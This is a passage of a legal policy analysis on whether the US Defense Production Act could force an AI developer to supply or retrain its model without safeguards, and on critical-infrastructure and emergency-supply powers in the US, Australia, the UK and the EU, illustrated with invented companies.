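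The statute lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone "he finds to be capable of their performance". A government lawyer would emphasize "capable", since Anthropic has the weights, the engineers and the chips, and so is plainly capable of retraining Claude. James Baker, the former military appeals judge, reads the text more cautiously in *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021). He points out that the same sentence begins with "performance under contracts or orders", and that "under" suggests a contract that already exists. "Acceptance", however, suggests new contracts. Judging by their websites, FEMA and the Department of Homeland Security seem to think companies must accept contracts even for products they don't ordinarily make. Baker argues that if Congress intended this, the law should state it clearly.

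The pandemic didn't set a legal precedent. Ford and General Motors don't ordinarily make ventilators, but they made them in partnership with companies that do, and Baker's impression is that officials dealt with the problem case by case. No court had to decide whether the president could have forced a reluctant carmaker to make them.

Commerce's rating rules give the company some room to refuse an order. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), a supplier may refuse an order "for an item not supplied or for a service not performed". The Transportation Department's parallel rule for civil transport, in the eCFR, instead lets a supplier refuse a service "not capable of being performed". A developer that could retrain its model but never does so for customers would have a ground for refusal under Commerce's wording but not under Transportation's.

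That ground has two weaknesses. First, Commerce can withdraw it, like the other grounds, and a court would then have to decide whether the statute itself covers new products, which the regulation can't settle. Second, the supplier must not discriminate among customers, so a developer that wants to keep this ground has to refuse the same terms to everyone. Suppose Tarn Labs forbids the use of its model for surveillance but once waived that clause for a company that makes police equipment. It would struggle to tell the defence department that it doesn't supply the model without the clause.

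Anthropic's own record is mixed. Lee and colleagues describe Claude Gov, a version that the company had adapted for national security work with fewer restrictions than the civilian model, and a contract addendum that let government customers do things civilians could not, such as analysing lawfully collected foreign intelligence. A defence consultant suggested to Axios that Anthropic could argue in court that the DPA speeds up the production of commercially available goods, whereas Claude for government is custom-built software. That argument could easily hurt Anthropic's case, because a company that already customises its models for the government provides something close to the service the government wants. Anthropic has a better argument in Amodei's statement that its contracts with the department had never included either of the two uses.

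### Earlier access to the same service

The mildest demand is for the government to get the same model on the same terms as other customers, but before them. The law on this is well settled. Baker reports that the Defense Department puts priority ratings on about 300,000 contracts a year.

A developer can say that it can't meet the date, or that it has earlier rated orders to fill. If it has no government contract, it can also make Baker's argument about the word "under". That argument is weak on its own, since the same sentence of the statute mentions acceptance. Anthropic couldn't have used it because it already had a contract.

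But the usage policy still applies under a priority order for the same service. The regulation lets a supplier refuse a buyer who won't meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", and a published usage policy appears to be such a term. The Pentagon already had Claude, so an order that delivered it sooner, with the two prohibitions still in place, would not have given the Pentagon anything it wanted.

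### The same model without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon was most likely to demand the removal of contract terms that forbid certain uses. Such an order would leave the model's weights unchanged.

The government's case is that the product doesn't change, because the model has the same weights and capabilities whatever the contract contains. An order could use this argument in two ways. Commerce could direct that the supplier may not refuse an order because it omits the supplier's usual terms, and the Pentagon could then place a rated order without them. Or the president could use the allocation clause, which contains the phrase "upon such conditions". A government lawyer would argue that freedom from the supplier's restrictions is one of those conditions.

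Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and this argument has some merit. An insurance policy consists almost entirely of its terms, and an insurer forced to delete all the exclusions would rightly say that it was now selling a different product. A model is different because a working system exists apart from the contract, but customers buy a service, and nobody could buy this one without the restrictions.

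The company could also dispute what "conditions" means. In its Korean War rationing, the government decided who got the metal and for what. On a narrow reading, the clause covers only conditions of that sort and doesn't let the government rewrite a seller's contract with its customer. Past practice doesn't show which reading is right. The only later use that Baker found was to earmark civilian aircraft for emergencies, so nobody has tested "manner", "conditions" or "extent". He advised officials to ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel for its view in advance and urged Congress to add guidance. He also suspected that the clause's breadth makes presidents hesitant to use it. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service.

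The president must deem an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", and Anthropic could also dispute this on the facts. It could argue that if the Pentagon has no interest in mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, removing the clauses that forbid them meets no defence need. The Pentagon would probably answer that it needs to know a supplier won't object halfway through an operation. Officials had claimed that Anthropic raised concerns about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, although Amodei denied it. Anthropic would probably lose this point under the present text, because courts defer heavily on such judgements and "appropriate" is a very loose word. It would have a better chance if Congress deletes "or appropriate", as H.R. 7688 proposes.

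Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), who said that neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right for contract terms alone, but only just, because the argument rests on a few words that no modern court has interpreted.

If the government wins, it might also achieve less than officials expect. A new contract does not change the safeguards trained into the model, so the model could still refuse some of the tasks that the contract now allows.

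### A model retrained without its safeguards

The most far-reaching demand would be to change the model itself to remove those refusals. A senior defence official told Axios that the aim was to make Anthropic adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs "without any safeguards". Amodei also wrote of a threat to force the removal of safeguards, but by that he meant the two prohibitions in the contract. He and the official may have meant different things, and an order would have to specify which, because the government's legal position is much weaker if it wants the model retrained.

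The government's best textual argument is that the DPA's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item. Retraining a model is development, and a frontier model is presumably critical technology. The government could add that Anthropic had already made one special version of its model for it.

Developers build safeguards into a model during training, for instance by rewarding the kind of answers that human raters prefer, or by training it against a written set of principles, a method Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. Lee and colleagues, setting out the company's side, argue that removing these safeguards produces a fundamentally different system whose behaviour is unpredictable. This goes too far as a general rule, since their own description of Claude Gov shows that a developer can loosen some restrictions and still have a usable product. Anthropic would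 do better to argue that going from fewer safeguards to none is a big step, and that it had never sold or vouched for a model with none. Rozenshtein agrees that a retrained model looks much more like a new product than a model with a different contract does.

An order to retrain would also be hard to write. Anyone can check whether Halden has delivered 600,000 accelerator-hours, but "without safeguards" doesn't specify how the retrained model must behave. It's unclear whether a model would comply if it still declined one request in fifty, or if the retraining made it worse at planning. The Pentagon would need to define the behaviour it wanted and a test for it. It would also depend on the cooperation of engineers who thought the work was wrong, and the DPA can't compel them to stay in their jobs.

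It is also unclear who would pay if the retrained model hurt someone. Baker reads the DPA's liability shield as covering claims for broken contracts but not tort claims, which are lawsuits over injury or damage. The section refers to "damages or penalties" without any such exception, so a court might well disagree with him. Still, a developer would take a real risk by supplying a system for choosing targets that it had publicly warned was unreliable. Dodge told AP that the government had never used the DPA to compel a company to make a product the company considered unsafe.

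### Whether the major questions doctrine applies

Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they let the executive branch rely on ambiguous text to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs, so lawyers had it in mind in February.

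The doctrine is hard to use against the DPA, because Congress wrote the act so that the president could direct private industry. The act clearly authorises priority orders, which put defence contracts first. The doctrine becomes more useful to a developer the further a demand goes beyond such orders. A judge can accept that Congress authorised priority orders and still doubt that it authorised the president to redesign a product.

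The government would reply that one order to one company is hardly a major question. That is a fair point about the order, but courts also consider what else a reading of the law would permit, which helps the developer here. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum written while Biden's reporting order was in force, considered how officials might use the same title of the DPA to restrain AI. They might allocate scarce chips only to developers that met licensing requirements, or order the others to prioritize different work over dangerous models. LawAI called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use and thought it unlikely. Yet if "conditions" is broad enough to let the government order safeguards removed from a model, it is broad enough to let a later president order more added. The DPA would then also serve as a general law for regulating AI, which Congress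 has failed for years to agree on.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that, under the doctrine, an agency would need new legislation before it could require developers to get approval to release their models. They were considering safety regulation. Courts give the executive more room in military purchasing, so their conclusion applies only partly here. It is most persuasive against an order to retrain a model, which is more like regulating a product's design than buying the product.

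### The Apple cases

In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write custom software to unlock iPhones. Rozenshtein considers this the closest analogy to forced retraining because in both cases the government wants a company's engineers to build something that defeats a protection they deliberately built in.

The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that lets courts fill gaps in their powers. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused the request, writing that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer". The Defense Production Act provides a stronger legal basis because it expressly gives the government power to compel companies. The government could also issue the order without a judge's permission, and the company would have to comply or go to court, with a possible prison sentence if it wrongly refused.

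Another difference that helps the government is that a retrained Claude could stay on classified networks while civilian customers kept using the ordinary one, whereas unlocking software threatens everyone who owns the same kind of phone. The retrained version would be dangerous mainly if someone stole it.

The New York ruling doesn't bind other courts and concerns a different statute, so it is useful to a developer mostly as a sign of how a judge may react. Rozenshtein thinks courts may balk at forcing a company to build something fundamentally at odds with its own product, even where a statute gives the government real power to compel. Baker, writing five years before the ultimatum, cited the Apple litigation as a warning to anyone planning to use the DPA on AI. He thought that governments tend to overreach in a crisis and that a lawsuit risks exposing trade secrets. He wanted Congress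 to settle the law's reach beforehand, which it hasn't done.

### Whether training a model is speech

Baker also expected a challenge under the First Amendment, whose protection of free speech limits the government's power to make people express views they reject. A developer decides during training which requests its model should refuse and what values its answers should reflect. The argument is that if these are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, an order to reverse them compels the company to express something it disagrees with.

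The closest Supreme Court case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). According to Rozenshtein, the court recognised that some algorithmic curation (the selection and ordering of content by software) is protected expression, but several justices were sceptical about how far that protection extends. A developer would argue that shaping a model's answers involves at least as much judgement as ranking posts. A sceptic would reply that a model composes new text for each request, which its developer hasn't seen, let alone chosen.

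Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They draw on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about a researcher who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. The district court treated the software as speech. On appeal, as Mark and Scher read the decision, the court did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs and people don't normally read. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and later courts have considered how functional the software is. Weights are even less readable than object code, and retraining changes them, so under this approach the developer starts with a weak claim to protection.

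Anthropic could try to shift attention to how the weights were made. Constitutional AI begins with principles written in ordinary language, and an order forcing Anthropic's staff to rewrite those principles would look much more like compelled speech than an order about a file of numbers would. The government could answer that it doesn't care what Anthropic writes as long as the model does the job.

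The setting is a bigger problem for the developer's speech argument. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the people who use the model as a tool, and here the user is the government. A target list that Claude drew up on a classified network would reach a few military planners, and none of them would read it as Anthropic's opinion. The speech argument would be much stronger against an order that changed what Claude told the public. Against the Pentagon's demand, it looks like a supporting argument. It is weaker still as a defense of the usage policy alone, because limits on what a customer may do with a product are ordinary contract terms.

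The table shows how strong the government's case is for each demand under the law as of 5 December 2026, and which facts are most likely to change the result.

| Demand | Government's legal position | What would help the government | What would help the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier access to the same service, on the usual terms | Strong | An existing contract; capacity to meet the delivery date | A date it can't meet; earlier rated orders |
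| The same model without its usage policy | Uncertain, leaning slightly towards the government | A Commerce direction that removes the grounds for refusal; proof that the developer has waived the same terms for someone else | A record of applying the terms to every customer; official statements that the military doesn't want the forbidden uses |
| A model retrained without its trained-in safeguards | Weak | A similar version that the developer already supplies; a new statute that clearly covers changes to a product | Evidence that the work is substantial and the result unsafe; an order that would also change what the public's version says |

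## Designating AI companies as critical infrastructure

A government that designates a company as critical infrastructure usually wants it to protect what it already has and to tell officials when that protection fails, whereas a priority order makes a company supply something. The United States, Australia and the United Kingdom all use this designation, but it gives their governments very different powers. In the US it mostly brings offers of help, while in Australia it can lead to the signals intelligence agency working on a company's servers.

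### How the United States designates a sector

A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The president divides this infrastructure into sectors, currently 16, by memorandum, most recently National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024. Each sector has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates work across the sectors and leads eight of them.

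CISA has proposed four tests for deciding whether something should be a sector, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) applies to AI:

- Its assets provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting it would do debilitating harm.
- Existing rules and institutions don't adequately manage its risks.
- It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

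The president designates a sector by description, so a company can belong to one without being named individually. Officials separately identify "systemically important entities", which get priority for government help and attention.

Designation mostly brings companies help. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, describes critical infrastructure as a special category for things the population and economy depend on. Companies in this category can get incident response, security software and real-time threat intelligence, often for free. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes the partnerships between government and these companies as voluntary.

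The main exception is incident reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once CISA issues a final rule. *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts that the rule will be late and reports that CISA cancelled public meetings planned for March and April because its parent department had run out of money. A notice of 26 May, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), rescheduled the meetings for June and still treated the rule as a proposal.

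The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that designating AI would bring the industry under this reporting duty. Designation would probably make less difference than that suggests, because the rule proposed in April 2024 would already cover any company in the 16 sectors that is too large to count as a small business. A big cloud provider surely belongs to the information technology sector, and a big AI developer probably does too.

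Companies can also take part in government consultations on critical infrastructure without a new sector being created. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem abolished the old system of industry councils in March 2025, and CISA replaced it on 1 July 2026 with a framework called ANCHOR-CI. According to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*, the framework will run for two years unless the secretary extends it. AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, reports that its members can include organisations in "emerging industries".

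Hayden thinks ANCHOR-CI lets the CISA director add individual companies to existing sectors. CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a commentary by a former CISA employee, describes a narrower power to approve and remove council members. On that reading, Tarn Labs could join a council on AI threats without any change to its legal duties.

### The argument over adding AI

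In May 2026, Congress was asking whether AI data centres should count as critical infrastructure. Matt Wyckhouse, a security company founder who favours the idea, said in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) that designation "is only the starting point". A month later, American Security Project objected that, without a designation, no federal agency is responsible for leading the national response to an attack on a data centre. Iranian drones have already hit Amazon data centres.

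The report from Americans for Responsible Innovation followed in August. It proposed a much wider sector, led by CISA, that would cover models and their weights, data centres, chip design and manufacture, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. In September, SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* supported the proposal but warned against using designation as a "regulatory hammer". It focuses mainly on recovery after an attack and favours designation that brings resources without a long compliance checklist.

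Advocates want CISA to lead an AI sector, but by July its acting director, Nick Andersen, already doubted that there should be one. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, Andersen describes AI as a capability that infrastructure produces. Data centres and communications networks are "probably critical" on this view, but AI itself isn't a separate kind of infrastructure. CISA is also moving away from labelling whole industries and towards identifying the systems whose loss would do the most damage.

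Andersen's view has some merit. HSToday's *From Code to Concrete* pointed out in November 2025 that running AI models already involves the information technology, energy, telecommunications, water and critical manufacturing sectors. In 2024 the White House declined to make space a sector because space systems were already part of so many others. It also turned down the bioeconomy because it thought the risks weren't unusual enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation has a good answer to the bioeconomy comparison, which is that stolen model weights and poisoned training data have no close equivalent elsewhere. Its answer to the space comparison is weaker. It argues correctly that no existing agency has authority over AI's risks on the necessary scale, but a president could give an existing agency that job without creating a sector.

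The disagreement matters most for the security of the model itself. If CISA protects only the facilities, it will focus on power cuts, fires and drones, but an intruder can copy a model's weights without damaging the building. Someone in government needs to be responsible for that threat, whether or not the president designates AI as a critical infrastructure sector.

Hayden expects a turf war over which agency takes charge, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken leading roles in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, expects OpenAI, Anthropic and data centre operators to receive the designation eventually. But he thinks the existing 16 sectors work so differently from one another that telling a seventeenth to copy them would give it little guidance. In November, Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that CISA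 wasn't on the task force, and that experts thought this could hamper its work with infrastructure operators.

As of early December 2026, there was still no critical infrastructure sector for AI. Blaze Media's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026) quotes a 2 December statement in which the administration said it was bringing together AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies "and our critical infrastructure providers". The wording suggests that its drafters saw critical infrastructure providers as a separate group from the AI, cloud and chip companies, though one sentence in a press statement is weak evidence of policy.

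### Which security measures need a designation

The most recent call for action is *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026), published on 30 November by the law and policy site Just Security. It argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

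A president could do a good deal to improve AI developers' security without designating them as critical infrastructure. Intelligence agencies can warn a developer about a foreign hacking group, within the limits on sharing classified information. Government specialists can test a developer's defences if it invites them. Departments can write security requirements into their contracts, which would bind any developer that wanted the business.

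The measures that need a designation are those built on the sector system, such as giving AI its own lead agency under the presidential memorandum and a place in the national risk management plan. A designation wouldn't create a general duty to meet a security standard, so the president would need statutory authority to impose one. Americans for Responsible Innovation implicitly accepts this, because it asks the president for the designation but asks Congress to empower the executive to set security baselines.

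### Australia: from a report to an intervention

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 imposes duties for assets classed as critical infrastructure. These assets can be facilities, networks, computer programs or data, as long as they are in Australia. The duties fall mainly on the "responsible entity" for each asset, usually the company that runs it.

One class covers data storage and processing. A commercial data centre falls into this class if its operator knowingly uses it wholly or primarily to serve government bodies, or to handle "business critical data" for companies that run other critical infrastructure. Business critical data includes personal information on at least 20,000 people and the information needed to run a critical asset. A data centre that hosts hospital records for a state government would qualify. One that spends most of its time training Tarn's models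 probably wouldn't, however valuable the models were, because the test depends on the customers and their data.

The home affairs minister can close this gap with a private declaration. The minister must be satisfied that the asset is critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and that public knowledge of its status would be risky. The company normally gets 28 days to comment on the proposal, or less in urgent cases. The minister then notifies the company but doesn't publish the declaration. The company can commit an offence by disclosing it without authority, so customers may never learn of their provider's status.

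A company responsible for a critical data asset must give the government details of its ownership and operation, maintain a risk management programme, and report cyber incidents. It has 12 hours to report an incident that materially disrupts essential goods or services, and 72 hours to report other incidents with a relevant impact, such as a loss of confidentiality. A company that fails to report can face a penalty of 250 penalty units, or A$82,500 at the unit value of A$330 set in November 2024. That value is due for indexation in July 2026.

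The minister can go further and declare a critical asset a "system of national significance", again privately and after consultation. The minister considers how much harm its failure would do and how many other critical assets depend on it. The head of the home affairs department can then require the company to do any of four things:

- write and maintain a plan for responding to cyber incidents;
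- hold exercises to test how it would respond;
- assess its systems for vulnerabilities;
- send system information to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency.

If the company isn't technically capable of sending the system information, the department can make it install software that does so. The information can't include personal information. A company that breaks these duties faces a maximum of 1,000 penalty units, or A$330,000 at the same rate.

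The strongest powers are for serious incidents, whether or not the asset is a system of national significance. Before using them, the minister must be satisfied that an incident is happening, has happened or is imminent, that it affects or is likely to affect a critical infrastructure asset, and that there is a material risk of serious prejudice to the country's stability, defence or national security. There must also be no other regulatory system that could deal with the incident practically and effectively. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

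The mildest power is an order for information. A company that ignores it risks a civil penalty of up to 750 units (A$247,500).

An action direction orders the company to do something, such as disconnect a server, or to refrain from doing something. The government can issue one only if the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to resolve the incident. The direction must be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible, and the minister must consult the company first unless the delay would defeat the purpose. Disobeying is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to 600 penalty units (A$198,000) for a company. The maximum fine is lower than the one for withholding information, but executives will pay more attention to the prison sentence.

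If even an action direction wouldn't work, the minister can authorise the department to ask the Signals Directorate to intervene. The prime minister and the defence minister must both agree. The directorate's staff can then access and alter the company's computers, install programs, copy or delete data, and disconnect machines. The company must help them. Amendments in 2024 extended the first two powers to incidents such as floods and physical attacks, but intervention is still only for cyber incidents.

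The government can take control of a hacked company's network only if it shows that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the problem itself. A competent provider that cooperates should never face an intervention, and the threat of one gives it a good reason to cooperate early.

### The United Kingdom: a label first, and duties later

On 12 September 2024 the British government designated the country's data centres as critical national infrastructure in a ministerial statement (UK Parliament, *Designation of UK Data Infrastructure as Critical National Infrastructure*, 2024). It said this would allow it to support the sector during critical incidents. The Record, a cyber security news site, noted that the designation brought no new regulation by itself and served mainly as a guide for officials on whom to prioritise. Thirteen other sectors, including energy, water and finance, already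 had this status.

The duties are to come from UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), which the government introduced in November 2025. Clause 4 makes data centres an essential service under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018. According to Mondaq's legal briefing *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the Bill covers a data centre with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the operator uses it only for its own needs. It applies to foreign operators that provide the service in the UK, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them.

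Under these thresholds, whether the Bill covers an AI developer depends on its data centres, not on how dangerous its models are. Tarn would fall under the Bill if it built its own 10-megawatt data centre in Britain, but if it rented the same capacity, the duties would fall on its landlord. A cloud company with its own data centres might be regulated twice for the same operations, because the existing regulations already cover cloud services. Microsoft has asked the government to prevent this.

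Regulated companies would have to send an initial notice of an incident within 24 hours and a full report within 72. techUK's *What are the key areas of focus* explains that the Bill also covers incidents that could cause significant harm but haven't yet, and requires data centres to warn customers likely to have been affected. Fines can reach £10 million or 2% of global turnover for less serious breaches, and £17 million or 4% for serious ones, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. For a developer with £5 billion in turnover, 4% is £200 million, roughly 2,000 times the maximum Australian fine for defying an action direction.

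The Bill would also let a minister direct regulated companies, including data centre operators, to take "necessary and proportionate action" against imminent or live threats to national security, according to the UK government's *Power to direct regulated entities*. This power resembles an Australian action direction. A separate power, described in the UK government's *Power to direct regulators*, would work more slowly. For example, if a hostile state invaded one of Britain's partners, the minister could tell regulators to update their guidance for a period of greater danger.

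Parliament has kept adding to the Bill. Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that the government was considering a ban on buying from risky suppliers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* counts 64 government amendments and quotes Lord Holmes's warning that companies might need Cabinet Office clearance before signing technology contracts. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a "kill switch" that would let the state intervene when a model malfunctions or someone turns it into a weapon. His proposal comes closest to regulating the AI model itself, and the government resisted it, arguing that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off".

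By September 2026 the Bill had reached report stage in the House of Lords, according to Mondaq. On 19 October the government tabled a further amendment to help it understand how AI security incidents happen. Further regulations and consultation are expected to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Once the Bill becomes law, parts of it will still need secondary legislation to take effect.

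### One theft in three countries

Suppose Halden Compute, the invented cloud company, has opened 20-megawatt data centres in Sydney and Manchester alongside its American one. Tarn rents most of each. Halden discovers that an intruder with a stolen administrator password has copied the weights of Tarn's newest model. No customer has lost service, but the intruder still has access to part of the network, and officials suspect a foreign intelligence agency. The officials want Halden to hand over its records, disconnect the affected machines and let their own specialists inspect its systems. They also want Tarn to tell them what the stolen model can do.

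If the theft happens at the American site, CISA can offer help but can't order Halden to accept it. The FBI can get a warrant or subpoena for evidence, as police can in the other two countries, but it could do that in any theft case. If the CIRCIA rule were final and covered Halden, the company would have to report within 72 hours, and CISA could eventually subpoena the information if it didn't. CISA still couldn't order Halden to disconnect a machine, and adding AI to the list of critical infrastructure sectors wouldn't change any of these powers.

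In Sydney, the government's powers would depend on whether the minister had already privately declared Halden's site a critical asset. The site mostly trains Tarn's model, so it probably isn't one by default. Without a declaration, the government could only ask Halden to cooperate, unless the theft also affected another critical asset. With a declaration, Halden would have 72 hours to report the theft, because the theft hadn't disrupted an essential service. The minister could authorise an order for Halden's records at once if the theft posed a serious enough risk to national security. That would be easy to argue if Tarn's model were a frontier model that helps with cyberattacks, but hard if its weights were already free to download. If Halden refused to disconnect the machines, perhaps because it would lose a week's revenue, it could face an action direction and finally an intervention.

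Tarn, unlike Halden, is only a customer of the data centre. The Australian powers apply to an asset's owners, operators and managed service providers, so officials could give Halden orders but would have to ask Tarn about the model. The minister might avoid this by declaring the model's weights a critical asset, since the Act counts data as an asset. Nobody appears to have tried that with an AI model.

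In Manchester, the 2024 designation gets Halden a quick response from officials but gives them no power over the company. As a cloud provider, Halden already has to report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of its service, but this theft didn't interrupt service. Once the Bill's duties were in force, Halden would probably have to notify the regulator within 24 hours and warn Tarn. A minister could direct Halden to cut off the intruder, who is plainly still a threat. If the intruder had left a month ago, the government would have to find some continuing danger before it could issue a direction.

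| Where the theft happens | What the government could order | What it could only ask for |
|---|---|---|
| United States, December 2026 | Evidence, through ordinary criminal procedure | A voluntary report; disconnection; access for CISA's specialists; Tarn's account of the model |
| Australia, site not declared | Evidence, through ordinary criminal procedure | The same things as in the United States, unless another critical asset is affected |
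| Australia, site privately declared | A report within 72 hours; records; disconnection; in the last resort, intervention by the Signals Directorate | Tarn's account of the model |
| United Kingdom, before the Bill's duties apply | Evidence, through ordinary criminal procedure; a report if service continuity suffers | Disconnection; access for specialists; Tarn's account of the model |
| United Kingdom, with the Bill's duties in force | A report, starting within 24 hours; a warning to customers; necessary and proportionate action while the threat is live | Tarn's account of the model, unless Tarn is itself a regulated company |

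None of these powers would get the weights back. The Australian Act expressly rules out directing a company to take offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible, so the minister couldn't order Halden to break into the thief's server and delete the copy. An intruder needs to copy the file only once, so duties that apply before a theft, such as Australia's vulnerability assessments, are more useful to Tarn than any order issued afterward.

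## Duties to supply and to cooperate in the European Union and China

EU law does not require companies to supply computing in a crisis, and its crisis powers apply only after national governments jointly declare an emergency. In China, every organisation must always assist state intelligence work, and a decision to mobilise for defence adds duties to hand over equipment and put military work first.

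### Declaring an emergency in the EU

The European Union adopted the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (Regulation 2024/2747) in 2024 in response to the first months of COVID-19, when member states put up barriers against one another and the European Commission, the EU's executive, lacked a clear overview of who could make protective equipment. The regulation has applied since 29 May 2026.

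Declaring an emergency requires a vote by national governments in the Council. The Commission makes the proposal after taking the opinion of a board of member state representatives. The Council can activate the emergency mode for up to six months and extend it by up to six months at a time. In a milder vigilance mode, national authorities monitor supply chains and companies answer their questions voluntarily.

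A crisis must be an exceptional, unexpected and sudden event of extraordinary scale. The Commission and the Council need concrete evidence that the crisis obstructs the movement of goods, services or people and affects at least one vital sector before they can activate the emergency mode. The chip shortage that CNAS described in May would probably fail this test, because it was gradual and people saw it coming. A cyberattack that shut down several large cloud providers might pass, and the regulation's introduction gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example.

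A good or service becomes "crisis-relevant" only when the Council puts it on a list. It must be essential for responding to the crisis, and it must also be impossible to replace, impossible to get from other sources, or indispensable to vital social or economic activities. The Commission then needs a separate legal act for each measure it wants to use, and the act must specify which listed items the measure covers.

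### A request that a company can refuse

The measure closest to a US rated order is the priority-rated request, in which the Commission asks a company in the EU to produce or supply a listed good ahead of its other work. It can do this only if there is a severe and persistent shortage that the regulation's other measures couldn't fix, and it must first consult the member state where the company is established.

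The request must state that the company is free to refuse. The company doesn't have to give a reason, so the regulation doesn't need a list of permitted grounds for refusal like the American one.

If the company expressly accepts, it is bound, and the Commission adopts an act that fixes the quantity, the deadline and who gets the goods. Supplying those goods then takes precedence over the company's earlier commitments. The price must take account of opportunity costs, meaning what the company gives up by making other customers wait. That is more generous than the American rule, under which a company charges what it would for a comparable ordinary order.

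The company is also protected from breach-of-contract claims if it had to break the contracts to fill the order. This protection covers only contracts under the law of a member state, so a customer with a contract under New York law could still sue. A company might welcome a request, since it would be legally protected if it supplied a hospital before a car maker. But the protection doesn't apply if the company accepted the request solely to get out of a contract.

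A company that accepts and then fails to comply, deliberately or through gross negligence, risks a fine of up to €100,000, or €25,000 for a small or medium-sized business. For a server manufacturer with a €50 million order, a €100,000 fine would equal 0.2% of the order's value. Losing the protection against customers' claims could easily cost the manufacturer more.

### Whether cloud computing is covered

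Priority-rated requests cover goods but not services such as Halden's chip rental. If Halden had a data centre in Finland, the Commission couldn't send it a priority-rated request for 600,000 accelerator-hours a day, even one Halden was free to refuse. The regulation also excludes semiconductors and defence products. A complete AI server is probably still a good within its scope, even though it contains chips, but this seems to be untested.

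The Council could still list cloud computing as a crisis-relevant service, which would have some smaller effects:

- The Commission could ask Halden about shortages and disruptions. If a voluntary request failed, it could issue a formal one, and Halden would have up to 20 working days to answer or explain why it couldn't. The questions about capacity and stocks cover only goods, so Halden might not have to disclose how many chips were idle. The regulation sets no fine for ignoring the request.
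- Finland could not ban Halden from selling its hours to customers elsewhere in the EU.
- The Commission could buy computing on behalf of two or more member states that asked it to.

Cloud companies can also join voluntary crisis protocols, which set out in advance what each participant will do in an emergency. A protocol could reserve spare chips for hospitals, much like the proposed National Strategic Computing Reserve in the United States.

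The regulation leaves national security to the member states, so the Finnish defence ministry would have to rely on Finnish law if it wanted Halden's chips.

### Compulsory orders for chip makers

Under the European Union's *Chips Act* (2023), the Commission can require some chip makers to accept an order and put it ahead of others once the Council has activated a crisis stage for semiconductors. This power applies only to chip makers that accepted the obligation in return for a benefit. Some obtained a special status under the Act, which brings advantages such as faster permits, and others agreed to the possibility of such orders when they took public money.

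This power would do little to help a government that needs AI computing quickly. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced AI chips, and the Commission can't compel them to supply chips. Even a European factory that could make suitable chips would take months to deliver them.

Two pending proposals could change these rules. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), published on 3 June, would repeal the 2023 Act. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), its crisis tools would include priority-rated orders, information requests, monitoring and joint procurement. The proposal belongs to the same package as the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission announced in 2025 as part of a plan to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. That plan aims to build capacity rather than requisition it. Unless one of the two laws allows orders for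 computing services, the EU will be able to compel some chip factories in a crisis but no data centres.

### China's standing duty to assist intelligence work

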